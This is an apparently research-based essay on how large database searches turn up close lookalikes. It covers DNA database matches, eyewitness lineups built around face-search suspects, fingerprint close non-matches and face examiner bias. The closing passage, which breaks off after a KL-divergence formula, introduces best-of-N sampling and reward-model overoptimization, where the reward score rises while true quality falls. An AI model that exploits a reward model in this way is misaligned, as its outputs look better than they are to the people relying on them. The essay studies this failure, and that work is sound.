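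Donnelly and Friedman worry about the second mistake. They trust defence lawyers to point out that there is no other evidence and that several other people may share the profile. Relying on them is reasonable if jurors know how the police found the suspect, but Puckett's jurors didn't. *DNA database matches* (2020), a review of the dispute, finds the two ratios mathematically equivalent and favours $1/q$ for some searches and $1/(Nq)$ for others. One of its tests is which ratio comes closer to the posterior odds, given what else is known in the case. By that test, and with equal priors, a ratio of 3.25 would have misled Puckett's jury much less than a ratio of 1.1 million.

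### When the number of profiles matters

Pollanen argues that each side is right for a different range of $Nq$, the expected number of chance matches in a search. A full DNA profile has a random match probability of around one in a trillion, so even a search of a million profiles gives an $Nq$ of one in a million. The likelihood ratio is then so large that no realistic prior can outweigh it. In the system that flagged anyone who matched 15 of 1,000 attributes, $Nq$ was about 226, so a match was very weak evidence.

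In *People v. Nelson*, the Supreme Court of California considered one of the more reliable database matches. A search of 184,000 profiles led to a man whose profile had a random match probability of at most one in 930 sextillion (9.3 × 10²³). Dividing the strength of the match by 184,000 still leaves a likelihood ratio of about five billion billion. The court held that the jury had properly heard the uncorrected figure. The defence accepted that the semen was Nelson's but claimed that he and the victim had had consensual sex some days earlier, which a DNA match could not settle.

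Puckett's case, with an $Nq$ of 0.31, lies between these extremes. The choice of ratio can mislead a jury most in such cases. Chance matches on partial profiles occur. In 2004 Chicago detectives searched Illinois's database for a burglar's six-marker profile and found a woman named Diane Myers, who had been in jail when the burglaries took place.

Pollanen's division shows when the dispute matters in practice, but the two sides' formulas agree at every value of $Nq$. When a search produces many matches, both sides have to divide the probability of guilt among the people who matched. If the search flags the 226 innocent people and one guilty person, and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a 1 in 227 chance of being guilty.

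A small $Nq$ doesn't guarantee a reliable match either. If the database in the Puckett example had held only 1,000 of the 2,338,000 men, $Nq$ would have been below 0.001. But if one of them had matched, the probability that he was the source would have been 32%, close to the 35% for the full database. The risk of identifying the wrong person comes mainly from untested people, any of whom might share the profile.

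Someone who runs a database has a different question: what share of its single matches are correct in the long run? The answer given in *Forensic identification* (2012), a mathematical study of such problems, is that the odds are

$$\frac{1}{Nq} \times \frac{P(\text{source in database})}{P(\text{source outside})}$$

Suppose $q$ is one in a million, the database has 100,000 profiles, and it contains the source in half of cases. Then 91% of single matches are correct. Now suppose the operator adds 100,000 people who rarely commit crimes, which raises the chance that the source is included from 50% to 55%. The database solves more cases, but only 86% of its single matches are correct. So expanding a search can make its matches less reliable on average, even though excluding more people never weakens the case against a particular suspect.

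### What the argument for full strength assumes

The argument that searching does no harm assumes that a match has a tiny and well-understood chance of error. *Forensic identification* shows that even uncertainty about the random match probability $q$ weakens a match. If there are 10 million other possible sources and $q$ is exactly one in 100 million, there is a 91% probability that the suspect is the source. If one in 100 million is only an estimate, with a standard deviation as large as the estimate, the probability falls to 83%.

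The uncertainty was larger in Puckett's case because the laboratory could clearly read only five and a half of the usual thirteen markers. California required at least seven for a search, so the laboratory relied on inconclusive readings for two more, one of which had three possible interpretations. Each additional reading that the police would have accepted increases the probability of a coincidental match.

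Critics of the official random match probabilities often cite a test of Arizona's database, which found 122 pairs of people who matched at nine or more markers among 65,000 profiles. The result is less alarming given that 65,000 profiles form about 2.1 billion pairs, and a pair could match at any nine of the thirteen markers. Searching the database for one crime scene profile involves only 65,000 comparisons. But checking the probabilities properly requires access to large databases, which Washington Monthly reports the FBI refused to give outside researchers.

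Both papers that defend the full strength of the match set laboratory error aside, though both say courts must consider it. If an innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching because of a mix-up or contamination, the likelihood ratio can't exceed a million, even when the random match probability is one in 930 sextillion. Donnelly and Friedman point out that such errors may be rarer after a trawl, because laboratories process the crime sample and the suspect's sample at different times and often in different places.

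The argument also depends on a non-match ruling a person out. Someone whose DNA differs from the sample didn't leave it, but a face search can give the culprit a low score if he was photographed from a bad angle. A DNA search can also return no match, while a face search that ranks its candidates always puts someone first.

Evidence gathered after the search raises a different problem. Balding and Donnelly compare two cases with the same DNA match and the same weak eyewitness identification. In one, the witness comes first, and in the other, the police find the witness after a database search. They argue that a jury should treat the two cases alike if the match and the identification are independent in both. Donnelly and Friedman concede that the two may not be independent when the search comes first, because the match can influence police and witnesses who are eager to confirm that they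 have the right man. They regard this as a weakness in the later evidence, not in the DNA match, and one that lawyers can explain to a jury.

Later evidence can also contradict a match. In *Regina v. Adams*, an English rape case that Donnelly and Friedman discuss, a DNA match was almost the only evidence against the defendant. The victim didn't pick him out of a lineup, and she said that he looked about twenty years older than her attacker. Her judgment was useful because these DNA markers reveal almost nothing about a person's looks. An innocent man who matches by chance is no more likely than any other man to resemble the attacker, unless the two are close relatives. If neither the witness nor the officer running the lineup knows which man matched, the DNA result can hardly influence the choice. The same precaution would not be enough after a face search, because the search selects people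 who look like the attacker.

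## Eyewitness experiments: lineups with a suspect chosen for resemblance

Police often show a witness a lineup, either a row of people or a set of photos. One person is the suspect, and the others are *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. The administrator shouldn't know which person is the suspect, because a hint or a change of tone could steer the witness. This precaution is one of nine recommendations that Wells, Kovera and colleagues (2020) made for the American Psychology-Law Society in *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification*.

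Fillers serve as controls because they are known to be innocent. A witness who picks one is certainly mistaken, but the mistake does no harm, since nobody will arrest the filler. Picking an innocent suspect looks the same as a correct identification, so filler choices are the only errors police can count in real cases. In field studies of 6,734 identification attempts, witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time, according to *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, a talk by the psychologist Fitzgerald (2026).

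Fillers also protect an innocent suspect by drawing mistaken choices away from him. If a witness guesses among six equally plausible people, the suspect's risk of being picked is one in six. *Some background on Lineup Fairness*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, points out that the risk rises to one in two if only the suspect and one filler fit the witness's description.

### Estimating the risk to an innocent suspect

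Researchers stage crimes to measure mistakes that go undetected in real cases. Volunteers watch a video of a theft, for example, and then see one of two kinds of lineup. A *culprit-present* lineup includes the thief. In a *culprit-absent* lineup everyone is innocent, so picking anyone is a mistake.

Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*. Each of 1,584 students watched six short videos of someone stealing a laptop or tablet from a bag, and after each video tried to find the thief in a lineup of 6, 9 or 12 photos. About 29% chose someone from the six-person lineups that didn't contain the thief.

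No one in those lineups was designated as the suspect. Without a designated suspect, researchers usually estimate the risk to an innocent suspect by dividing the share of mistaken choices by the number of people in the lineup. For six people, 29% divided by six gives 4.9%. The estimates for 9 and 12 people were 4.3% and 3.4%, but the difference between the largest and smallest estimates was not statistically significant. If half of all suspects are guilty, a suspect chosen from a lineup of six would be guilty 92.3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 12.

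As Fitzgerald and colleagues state, the division assumes that the lineup isn't biased against the suspect, meaning that witnesses are equally likely, on average, to choose each member by mistake. That is reasonable if the suspect resembles the culprit no more than the fillers do, but a face search is meant to find someone who resembles the culprit more than almost anyone else. In the worst case, every witness who made a mistaken choice would choose the suspect, and his risk would be 29% instead of 4.9%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from about 12 to about 2.

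### Suspects who stand out

*Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016) reports an experiment on lineups that make the suspect stand out. Each of the 8,925 participants watched a video of a crime committed by a man with a distinctive facial feature. In the fair lineups, the researchers either gave all six men a similar feature or hid the same part of every face. In the unfair lineups, only the suspect had the feature. When the suspect was innocent, he was a man who fitted the culprit's general description, and the researchers had added the feature to his photo.

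Witnesses chose the innocent suspect in 35.8% of the unfair culprit-absent lineups and an estimated 9% of the fair ones. They also chose the guilty suspect more often in unfair lineups, 57% of the time compared with 28–31% in fair ones. The likelihood ratio of a choice was therefore about 3.2 in fair lineups and 1.6 in unfair ones. The lower ratio happens to match that of the hypothetical checker with the 60% false-accept rate.

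When the culprit was absent, about as many people mistakenly chose someone from the unfair lineups (57%) as from the fair ones (53% to 55%). But the unfair lineups shifted many of these mistaken choices from the fillers to the suspect. The witnesses' confidence didn't reveal the problem, because at every level of confidence a choice from an unfair lineup was less likely to be correct than one from a fair lineup.

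The 9% figure comes from dividing by six. Colloff and colleagues consider this a cautious estimate because an innocent suspect may not be the person in the lineup who looks most like the culprit. That makes sense for a suspect found through other evidence. But a suspect found through a face search probably is that person, and dividing by six will understate his risk.

The experiment only partly models a face search. In these unfair lineups, anyone can see that only one man has the distinctive feature, and a careful officer could correct the problem, but a lookalike found by a face search need not stand out from the fillers.

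### Suspicion based on appearance

Fitzgerald argues that an eyewitness is less reliable when police suspect someone because of how he looks. An innocent man linked to a crime by a mistaken fingerprint match or a chance DNA match has no special likeness to the culprit, so a witness will pick him out of a fair lineup only as often as any filler. A witness can pick an innocent man more often if police found him through a face search or a composite sketch, or if a victim noticed him in the street, because he was singled out for resembling the culprit.

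More witnesses may not help, because the same resemblance can mislead them all. Fitzgerald mentions Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whom four victims picked out of lineups after another victim had accused him in the street.

Lineup researchers haven't always allowed for the possibility that a suspect was chosen because he resembles the culprit. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Lineup fairness*, compared ways of choosing fillers in an experiment with 1,965 people. They drew their innocent suspects at random from men who fitted a general description of the culprit: white, in his twenties, tall, with short hair and stubble. They did not look for men with a similar face, "as police would never apprehend a suspect because he matches a perpetrator". A face search does find suspects by resemblance, so such experiments may underestimate how often witnesses mistakenly identify innocent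 suspects found this way.

The usual tests of fairness are also unlikely to catch the problem. According to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, a lineup is fair if only someone who remembers the culprit can tell the suspect from the fillers. To test this, researchers give the culprit's description to people who never saw the crime and ask them to pick the best match from the lineup. A lineup with a lookalike suspect can pass easily, because only someone who saw the culprit would notice the likeness.

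Carlson and colleagues put the same innocent suspect in two of their lineups, with different fillers in each. Witnesses chose him 22% of the time from one and 33% of the time from the other. The second lineup had the best fairness score of all the lineups with fillers matched to the description, and the researchers couldn't explain why so many people chose him from it.

No published experiment seems to have tested witnesses on innocent suspects whom a face recognition system picked from a large database. The closest substitute is the third experiment in *The single lineup paradigm* (Oriet and Fitzgerald, 2017), which used three pairs of men who looked alike. Judges had earlier sorted photos of about 300 people into piles by resemblance, and for each pair, between 40% and 53% of the judges had put both men in the same pile. In the culprit-absent condition, volunteers watched a ten-second video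 of one man from a pair and then saw a lineup with the other man as the suspect.

In the version closest to police practice, the researchers chose the fillers by comparing them with the suspect. The suspect attracted 17 of the 22 mistaken choices when the fillers looked little like him, and 13 of 33 when they looked a lot like him. Dividing the overall rate of mistaken choices by six would have put his risk of being chosen at about 6% and 9%, but witnesses chose him 26% and 21% of the time.

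Resemblance doesn't always have this effect. The first two experiments in the same paper used one pair of men. Judges had rated one man as more similar to the other than about 95% of a set of 277 faces. Yet when he was the suspect and the fillers matched him, only about 5% of witnesses in the second experiment mistook him for the other man, the culprit. When the two men swapped roles and the fillers matched the culprit instead, the rate was 18% or 38%, depending on how closely they matched.

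Real face searches could produce higher or lower rates. A database of millions presumably contains much closer lookalikes than a set of 300, but software may not judge resemblance as people do, so its top hit won't necessarily look right to a witness. Researchers could test this by removing the culprit from a large database, searching it with a still from the crime video and putting the top hit in a lineup. Repeating this with databases of different sizes would show how quickly the risk grows.

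Witnesses sometimes search social media for the culprit themselves, so the same memory is used both to choose a suspect and to check that choice. Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Detectives*, tested how such searches affect a later lineup. Their 285 participants watched a video of a man stealing a handbag. Some then browsed a mock social media site that included either the thief or a lookalike, while a control group did something else. A week later, everyone saw a six-person lineup.

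When the thief was in the lineup, only 11% of the witnesses who had seen the lookalike online identified him, and more than half said the thief wasn't there. In each of the other two groups, 45% identified him. The lookalike did harm mostly by making witnesses miss the thief.

The other lineup contained the lookalike instead of the thief, and there was no significant effect (p = 0.75). About 45% of those who had seen the lookalike online mistakenly chose someone, against 38–39% in the other groups. Of the 42 people who had seen the lookalike online, 10 chose him, compared with 4 of the 44 in the control group. That difference is in the expected direction, but it was well within the range of chance in a test across all three groups.

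The study used only one culprit and one lookalike, so it can't show how general either result is. It also differed slightly from a police face search because the participants had seen the lookalike before the lineup, which may have altered their memory of the thief. After a police search, a witness may see the lookalike for the first time in the lineup, with an undisturbed memory, and still mistake him for the culprit.

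### Whether better fillers can repair the lineup

An obvious remedy is to surround the lookalike with fillers who resemble him closely. Oriet and Fitzgerald tested this in their third experiment and also tried matching the fillers to the culprit. The last column of the table is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Fillers | Guilty suspect chosen | Innocent lookalike chosen | Likelihood ratio |
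|---|---|---|---|
| Little like the suspect | 77% | 26% | 3.0 |
| Much like the suspect | 60% | 21% | 2.9 |
| Little like the culprit | 77% | 35% | 2.2 |
| Much like the culprit | 60% | 8% | 7.5 |

The percentages for guilty suspects are the same in both halves of the table because matching fillers to a guilty suspect is the same as matching them to the culprit. Matching the fillers more closely to the suspect greatly reduced correct identifications and barely protected the innocent lookalike, so picking the suspect was no stronger evidence of guilt than before. Matching them to the culprit reduced correct identifications just as much but more than tripled the likelihood ratio.

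The evidence for a difference between the two methods is not very strong. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.026), but not in a follow-up that treated each pair of men as one unit. The follow-up had only three pairs, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

There is good reason to expect the difference, though. Oriet and Fitzgerald describe an example from earlier work by Clark and Tunnicliff, in which an innocent suspect shares four of the culprit's eight features. Each filler shares four features with the suspect, but the culprit has only two of those four. So although the fillers look like the suspect, he still looks more like the culprit than any of them do. Making the fillers resemble the suspect more closely helps only to the extent that it also makes them resemble the culprit.

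Navon (1992), in *Selection of lineup foils by similarity to the suspect*, concluded that lineups of the time could show only whether the suspect resembled the offender even slightly more than he fitted the initial description. That is useful to know about a suspect found through a fingerprint, since an innocent man would have no particular likeness to the offender. But a suspect found through a face search will almost certainly show that resemblance whether or not he is guilty.

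Police normally can't match fillers to the culprit because they don't know what he looks like. After a face search, they at least have the image they searched with. They could take fillers from the same list of candidates if they could show that those people were innocent, perhaps because they were in prison at the time. An innocent suspect would then be one lookalike among several, and dividing by the size of the lineup would be more reasonable again. This is an inference from the matched-pair experiments and would need to be tested with real search results.

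Such a lineup might be too hard even for a good witness. Carlson and colleagues tested an extreme version with computer-generated faces that differed in only one feature, such as the eyes. Participants chose someone from 72% of the culprit-absent lineups, compared with 19% when the eyes, nose and mouth all varied. In *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, McKinley and Peterson (2023) describe the aim as a "sweet spot" between too similar and too different, and complain that researchers have no common definition of either.

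A common recommendation is to match fillers to the witness's description instead of the suspect's face. In the main experiment by Carlson and colleagues, this raised correct identifications from 38% to 57–58% and made witnesses better overall at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. But the innocent suspects in that experiment merely fitted the description. An innocent suspect who is a lookalike of the culprit will probably match the witness's memory better than fillers who share only his age, hair and build.

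### Evidence before the lineup

Better fillers can't change the base rate, which here is the share of lineups that contain a guilty suspect. This is one reason to follow another recommendation by Wells and colleagues, that police should have evidence-based suspicion of a person before putting him in a lineup.

Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, show how much the base rate of guilty suspects matters. They imagine a witness with a good memory who would pick a guilty suspect 46% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time. This witness's choice makes guilt 95% probable only if at least 55% of lineups contain a guilty suspect. For a weaker witness, with rates of 31% and 7%, the figure is 81%.

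The base rate in real lineups may be well below that. Cohen and colleagues discuss an earlier estimate that about 35% of robbery lineups in Houston contained a guilty suspect. At that base rate, a choice by the stronger witness makes guilt about 90% probable, and a choice by the weaker one about 70%. For lookalikes among fillers who resemble them, the likelihood ratio of 2.9 would give a probability of 61%.

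A good face match can also raise the base rate, but it raises the witness's false-accept rate too. A fingerprint or a phone record that places the suspect near the scene can raise the base rate without raising the false-accept rate. A rule that requires only some evidence before a lineup therefore offers less protection when that evidence is a face match.

Lookalikes also make the base rate harder to estimate. The Houston figure came from a statistical model that relies on fillers. Witnesses should choose a guilty suspect more often than any one filler, but they should choose an innocent suspect in a fair lineup no more often than a filler. The model can therefore estimate the share of suspects who are guilty without anyone knowing which ones are.

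Cohen and colleagues tested the model on 10,137 decisions from 13 experiments in which researchers knew whether the suspect was guilty. It worked well for fair lineups, but it failed when the fillers were poor matches or when the innocent suspect seemed more familiar to witnesses than the guilty one. In one experiment with lineups biased towards the suspect, it estimated that close to 100% of suspects were guilty, whatever the true share was. If a police force found many of its suspects by face search, the model could make the force look unusually good at finding guilty people.

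## Experiments with fingerprint and face examiners

Unlike eyewitnesses, who have to compare a face with a memory, fingerprint examiners are trained and can study two prints side by side for as long as they need. They should therefore mistake a close resemblance for a match less often.

### Searching a fingerprint database

A *latent print* is a fingerprint that someone left by accident, for example at a crime scene. It is often smudged, distorted or incomplete. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how police search for its source. An examiner or a program marks small details, such as the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Software then searches the prints on file for similar arrangements of these points and returns a ranked list. An examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 candidates with the latent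 print and decides whether any came from the same finger.

If the person who left the print isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the top hit is the most similar of perhaps millions of wrong prints. Adding more people can't make the top hit less similar, but it can replace it with a closer match. Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014), in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, warn that examiners may therefore make more wrong identifications as databases grow, although a larger database is also more likely to contain the right person.

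Examiners call a lookalike print a *close non-match*. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a print from a different source that agrees with the latent print more than a randomly selected print would.

The FBI's switch to a new search system, Next Generation Identification, gave it reason to worry about close non-matches. The FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, which requests permission to run a new study of examiners, explains that the new system has a better algorithm and many more records. It finds the right person more often, but when that person isn't on file, it returns wrong candidates that are harder to tell from a true match.

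### Error rates from 0.1% to 28%

After the FBI misidentified Brandon Mayfield from a fingerprint in the 2004 Madrid bombing case, a review committee recommended testing examiners' accuracy. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues reported the first large test in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints. The non-matching pairs were difficult comparisons that the FBI's old system had produced by searching 580 million fingers. Examiners made six wrong identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out true matches 7.5% of the time.

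Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, ran a similar test with pairs from the new system. They assigned each of 156 examiners 80 non-matching and 20 matching pairs and collected 14,224 responses. Examiners correctly identified 62.6% of matching pairs and wrongly identified 0.2% of non-matching ones, so an identification had a likelihood ratio of about 310. The study found no evidence that the new system had led to more wrong identifications.

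*Episode 282* (2025) of a podcast about fingerprint work reports 23 of these errors, and *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) lists 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs. The 2011 rate leaves out prints that examiners considered unusable. When the two rates are calculated in roughly the same way, they are 0.15% for 2011 and 0.24% for 2025, but 6 and 23 errors are too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

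These rates are for a single comparison, but a search produces a list of candidates. If an examiner compares 20 wrong candidates and has a 0.2% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one wrong identification is about 4%. The true figure is presumably lower, because candidates further down the list tend to be easier to rule out.

Koehler and Liu (2021) found far higher error rates in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches*. They studied a mandatory proficiency test, taken by 125 agencies, that included two close non-matches. Eldridge and colleagues identify the agencies as Chinese. On one pair, 17 of 107 agencies (15.9%) made a wrong identification, and on the other, 27 of 96 (28.1%) did. The remaining agencies presumably gave no definite answer. If all 125 are counted, the rates are still 13.6% and 21.6%.

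An identification has a likelihood ratio of at most 6.3 when the false-accept rate is 15.9%, and at most 3.6 when it is 28.1%, even if examiners recognize every true match.

Eldridge and colleagues list three other experiments with close non-matches. Langenburg and colleagues (2012) tested 158 experts on five close non-matches found by searching about 600 million fingerprint images. Neumann and colleagues (2013) used a single pair, which Liu and colleagues later gave to 29 experienced examiners. The Chinese agencies were also tested on this pair, and 15.9% of them made a mistake.

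| Study | Non-matching pairs | Wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | 224 from the FBI's old system | 0.1% (6 of 4,083) |
| Hicklin and colleagues | 151 from the FBI's new system | 0.2% (23 of 11,394) |
| Langenburg and colleagues | 5 close non-matches | 2.2% |
| Neumann and colleagues | 1 close non-match | 8.9% (11 of 124) |
| Liu and colleagues | The same pair | 10.3% (3 of 29) |
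| Koehler and Liu | The same pair | 15.9% (17 of 107) |
| Koehler and Liu | A new close non-match | 28.1% (27 of 96) |

### What may explain the gap

The FBI's 0.2% is an average over many pairs, but it doesn't seem to hide a few very deceptive ones. About 75 examiners judged each non-matching pair, and no two wrongly identified the same pair. A pair that fooled 15.9% of examiners would have fooled about 12 of the 75. So apparently none of the 151 pairs was nearly as deceptive, at least for these examiners, as the two in the Chinese test.

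Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers chose the pairs. The FBI used its search system to find wrong prints that were highly similar to the latent ones. But an expert may notice differences between two prints that the software scores as similar. The pair that fooled 15.9% of the Chinese agencies had already fooled examiners in two earlier studies. In the terms used earlier, both the scorer and the checker make errors on that pair, while on most of the FBI's pairs only the scorer seems to.

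Work by Eldridge and colleagues also suggests that the worst lookalikes are uncommon. They searched several police databases for close non-matches, then looked for good examples in a random list of 467 cases from the resulting collection. They found 35 that they all considered close. Experts had also tried to predict which areas of skin would produce lookalikes, but in a small test examiners made more errors on prints chosen without those predictions. Nobody seems to know yet how often an ordinary search returns a print as deceptive as the ones in the Chinese test.

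Caution may also have kept the FBI's error rate low. Examiners in the 2025 study answered "inconclusive" for 12.9% of non-matching pairs and judged the latent print unusable in another 17.2%. Some of those answers might have become wrong identifications if the examiners had been forced to choose. Counting only definite conclusions raises the rate from 0.2% to 0.29%, still far below 15.9%.

However, removing the inconclusive option doesn't always produce many errors. Eldridge and colleagues allowed no inconclusive answers in their own test and cropped the prints to hide obvious differences. Between 40 and 47 examiners judged each pair, and they made very few wrong identifications. But the examiners knew the study was about close non-matches, and the researchers think this probably made them more cautious.

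The 2025 study also tested different people. Its participants were practising American examiners who volunteered, while the Chinese test was mandatory. Volunteers may be more confident or more careful than their colleagues. Differences in training and standards may also have mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the pair that both earlier groups of researchers used had error rates of around 9% and 10% before the Chinese agencies saw it.

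A single participant made 13 of the 23 wrong identifications in the 2025 study. If that person judged all 80 assigned non-matching pairs, their error rate was about 16%, while the rate for everyone else was about 0.09%. One more volunteer like that would have raised the overall rate from 0.2% to 0.3%. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute some of the disagreement between examiners to differences in how much evidence they require before reaching a conclusion. A defendant's risk therefore depends partly on which examiner gets the case, and an average over 156 people shows little of this variation.

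Hicklin and colleagues suggest that the rate may also be low because agencies' precautions for searches of the new system are working. This is plausible, since examiners who know that large searches produce lookalikes may demand more agreement before they identify anyone. But the study did not randomly assign examiners to work with or without such precautions, so it can't show how much the precautions help.

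Both sets of results can be right about the pairs the researchers used. The 2025 study is good evidence that trained examiners usually reject the wrong candidates from a very large search. But a court has to judge one particular match, and the 0.2% rate could be much too low if the suspect's print is an exceptionally close non-match.

### Whether a second examiner would catch the mistake

In both FBI studies, no two examiners made the same wrong identification. Ulery and colleagues concluded that independent second checks would have caught all the false identifications in their test. This seems right for the prints they used. For each of the 23 errors in the 2025 study, roughly 75 people judged the same pair, and only one got it wrong.

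The lack of overlap is weaker evidence that examiners' errors are unrelated in general. If the 23 errors had fallen at random on the 151 pairs, we would expect only about one overlap, with roughly a 30% chance of none. The result rules out the possibility that a handful of pairs fooled many examiners, but not that examiners have a modest tendency to make the same mistakes.

The 2011 study shows signs of such a tendency. Its wrong identifications involved five latent prints. Four of the five came from galvanized metal, which was the source of 18% of all the latent prints in non-matching pairs. Many prints from that surface had light ridges where examiners expect dark ones. No two examiners wrongly matched the same pair, but several had trouble with the same kind of print.

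Missed matches are common enough to show more clearly whether examiners' errors are independent. If they were, a miss rate of 7.5% would mean that two examiners both wrongly ruled out a matching pair 0.56% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated that this actually happens 0.85% of the time. The figure is higher because some pairs are harder than others. In the 2025 study, other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions.

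Many agencies made the same wrong identification on the pairs in the Chinese test. On the more deceptive pair, if one agency had made the mistake, a randomly chosen second agency checking it without knowing the answer would have had a 27% chance of making it too.

Even if such pairs are rare, they can account for most of the errors that reach a second examiner. Suppose that any examiner has a 28% chance of accepting each of 100 wrong candidates out of 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of accepting each of the other 9,900. A first examiner will accept about 28 of the 100 and 10 of the rest. A second examiner who works independently will reject almost all of the 10 but accept about 8 of the 28. So about a fifth of the first examiner's mistakes will survive, even though each examiner's overall error rate is only 0.38%.

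Second checks in casework are often less independent than those in the FBI studies, where participants worked alone and had no earlier conclusion to agree with. According to Ulery and colleagues, professional guidelines required a second check of identifications but made it optional for other conclusions, so an examiner who receives a print to verify can often guess that a colleague has found a match. Gibb and Riemen add that the first examiner may say the case is easy, and that disagreeing with a respected colleague takes some courage. The results of the FBI studies therefore apply best to blind verification.

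### The effect of rank and background information

Search results can influence an examiner's judgment, as a colleague can. Dror and colleagues (2012) tested whether a candidate's position on the list of search results affects examiners' decisions. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or bottom.

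Wrong identifications were more likely to involve prints near the top of a list, even when the correct match was further down. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes this result as a bias towards whichever print appeared first.

In a normal search the top candidate is the most likely match, so it makes sense to look there first. But if a high rank made the examiner more willing to see a match, the examiner's conclusion partly repeats the software's ranking and is not fully separate evidence. Gibb and Riemen have suggested removing the scores and shuffling the list before the comparison. Examiners might then take longer to find true matches, which usually appear near the top, but their conclusions would add more evidence to the search result.

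Information about the suspect can have a similar effect. Stewart and Kukucka cite an early experiment by Dror and Charlton (2006), in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had judged before. This time the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments.

Stewart and Kukucka tested both kinds of influence with simulated face searches. Their 149 participants were members of the public, recruited online. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance camera image of a criminal with three faces that a search program had supposedly returned. The researchers had actually found the faces through Google image searches, and all three people were presumably innocent. Participants rated how similar each face was to the criminal's from 1 to 7, then chose the culprit or answered "none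 of them".

In one task, the researchers randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three faces. Participants gave the face with the highest score an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores did not affect whom they identified. Of the 110 people who chose someone, about a third chose each face. The scores of the matching prints also had no effect on Dror's fingerprint examiners, although position on the list did.

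The other task gave random biographical details instead of scores. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who chose someone, 51% picked the man with the record of similar crimes, 26% the man who had been in prison, and 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The effect on similarity ratings was smaller and only partly significant.

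A criminal record may be a legitimate reason to investigate someone, but it has nothing to do with whether two photos show the same face. If the record influences the face comparison, a detective who then considers both the record and the comparison counts the record twice.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a model of police work. The participants had no training, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a memory check about the candidates' information. All the faces in the scores task were white and all those in the biography task were Black, so race could explain why only the biographies affected identifications. And because every face in the scores task had a score of at least 84, the study can't show whether high scores encouraged people to choose someone rather than no one.

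Stewart and Kukucka think the study probably underestimates the bias, partly because the candidates didn't look very similar to the criminals. Even so, 74% of participants in the scores task and 57% in the biography task identified an innocent person.

### Professional face reviewers

Professional face examiners do better than the public, but much worse than the fingerprint results might suggest. Stewart and Kukucka cite White and colleagues (2015) and Towler and colleagues (2023) for average error rates of around 30% among these examiners in simulated searches, with large differences between individuals. The images in those studies were better than the blurred or partly hidden faces that investigators often work with.

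An error rate of 30% can include failures to recognize the right person, so it isn't necessarily a false-accept rate. As a rough illustration, suppose an examiner picks the right person from 70% of lists that include him and picks someone from 30% of lists that don't. A choice would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for the right person being on the list, which would raise a 50% chance that he is on it to 70%. An identification with the average likelihood ratio from the 2025 fingerprint study would raise the same 50% chance to more than 99%.

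Stewart and Kukucka cite Heyer and colleagues (2018), who found that longer candidate lists made identifications less accurate. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more wrong faces to choose from. Some face search systems return dozens or even hundreds of candidates.

Many people who review face searches are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Training might not help much, since studies have found small and inconsistent benefits. Practice can help if reviewers learn which of their choices were wrong. But when a reviewer picks an innocent lookalike and a witness then picks the same person, the reviewer may hear only that the witness agreed.

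## Best-of-N experiments with reward models

With a language model, researchers can set the size of the search, from one candidate to tens of thousands, and measure how good the top-ranked candidate is at each size. Researchers who test fingerprint or face examiners have to use whatever lookalikes a database contains.

The simplest search of this kind is *best-of-N sampling*. A language model independently writes N answers to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. A reward model scores each answer, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. To train a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which in each pair is better, and adjust the model until it tends to score the preferred answer higher.

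To test whether the search works, an experimenter needs a better measure of quality that plays no part in the selection. For mathematics problems this can be an answer key, and for open-ended questions it is often a much larger reward model. The experimenter tracks both measures as N grows. The reward model's score for the highest-scoring answer rises on average. *Overoptimization* occurs when this score keeps rising while the answer's true quality levels off or falls.

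Selection also changes which answers a user is likely to see. Put every answer the model could write in order of score, and let $u$ be an answer's position on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of N answers falls at $u$ with probability density $Nu^{N-1}$, so an answer at the very top becomes N times as likely as before. The usual measure of the overall change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of this factor over the answers that the search returns. Among top hits the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the divergence is

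$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

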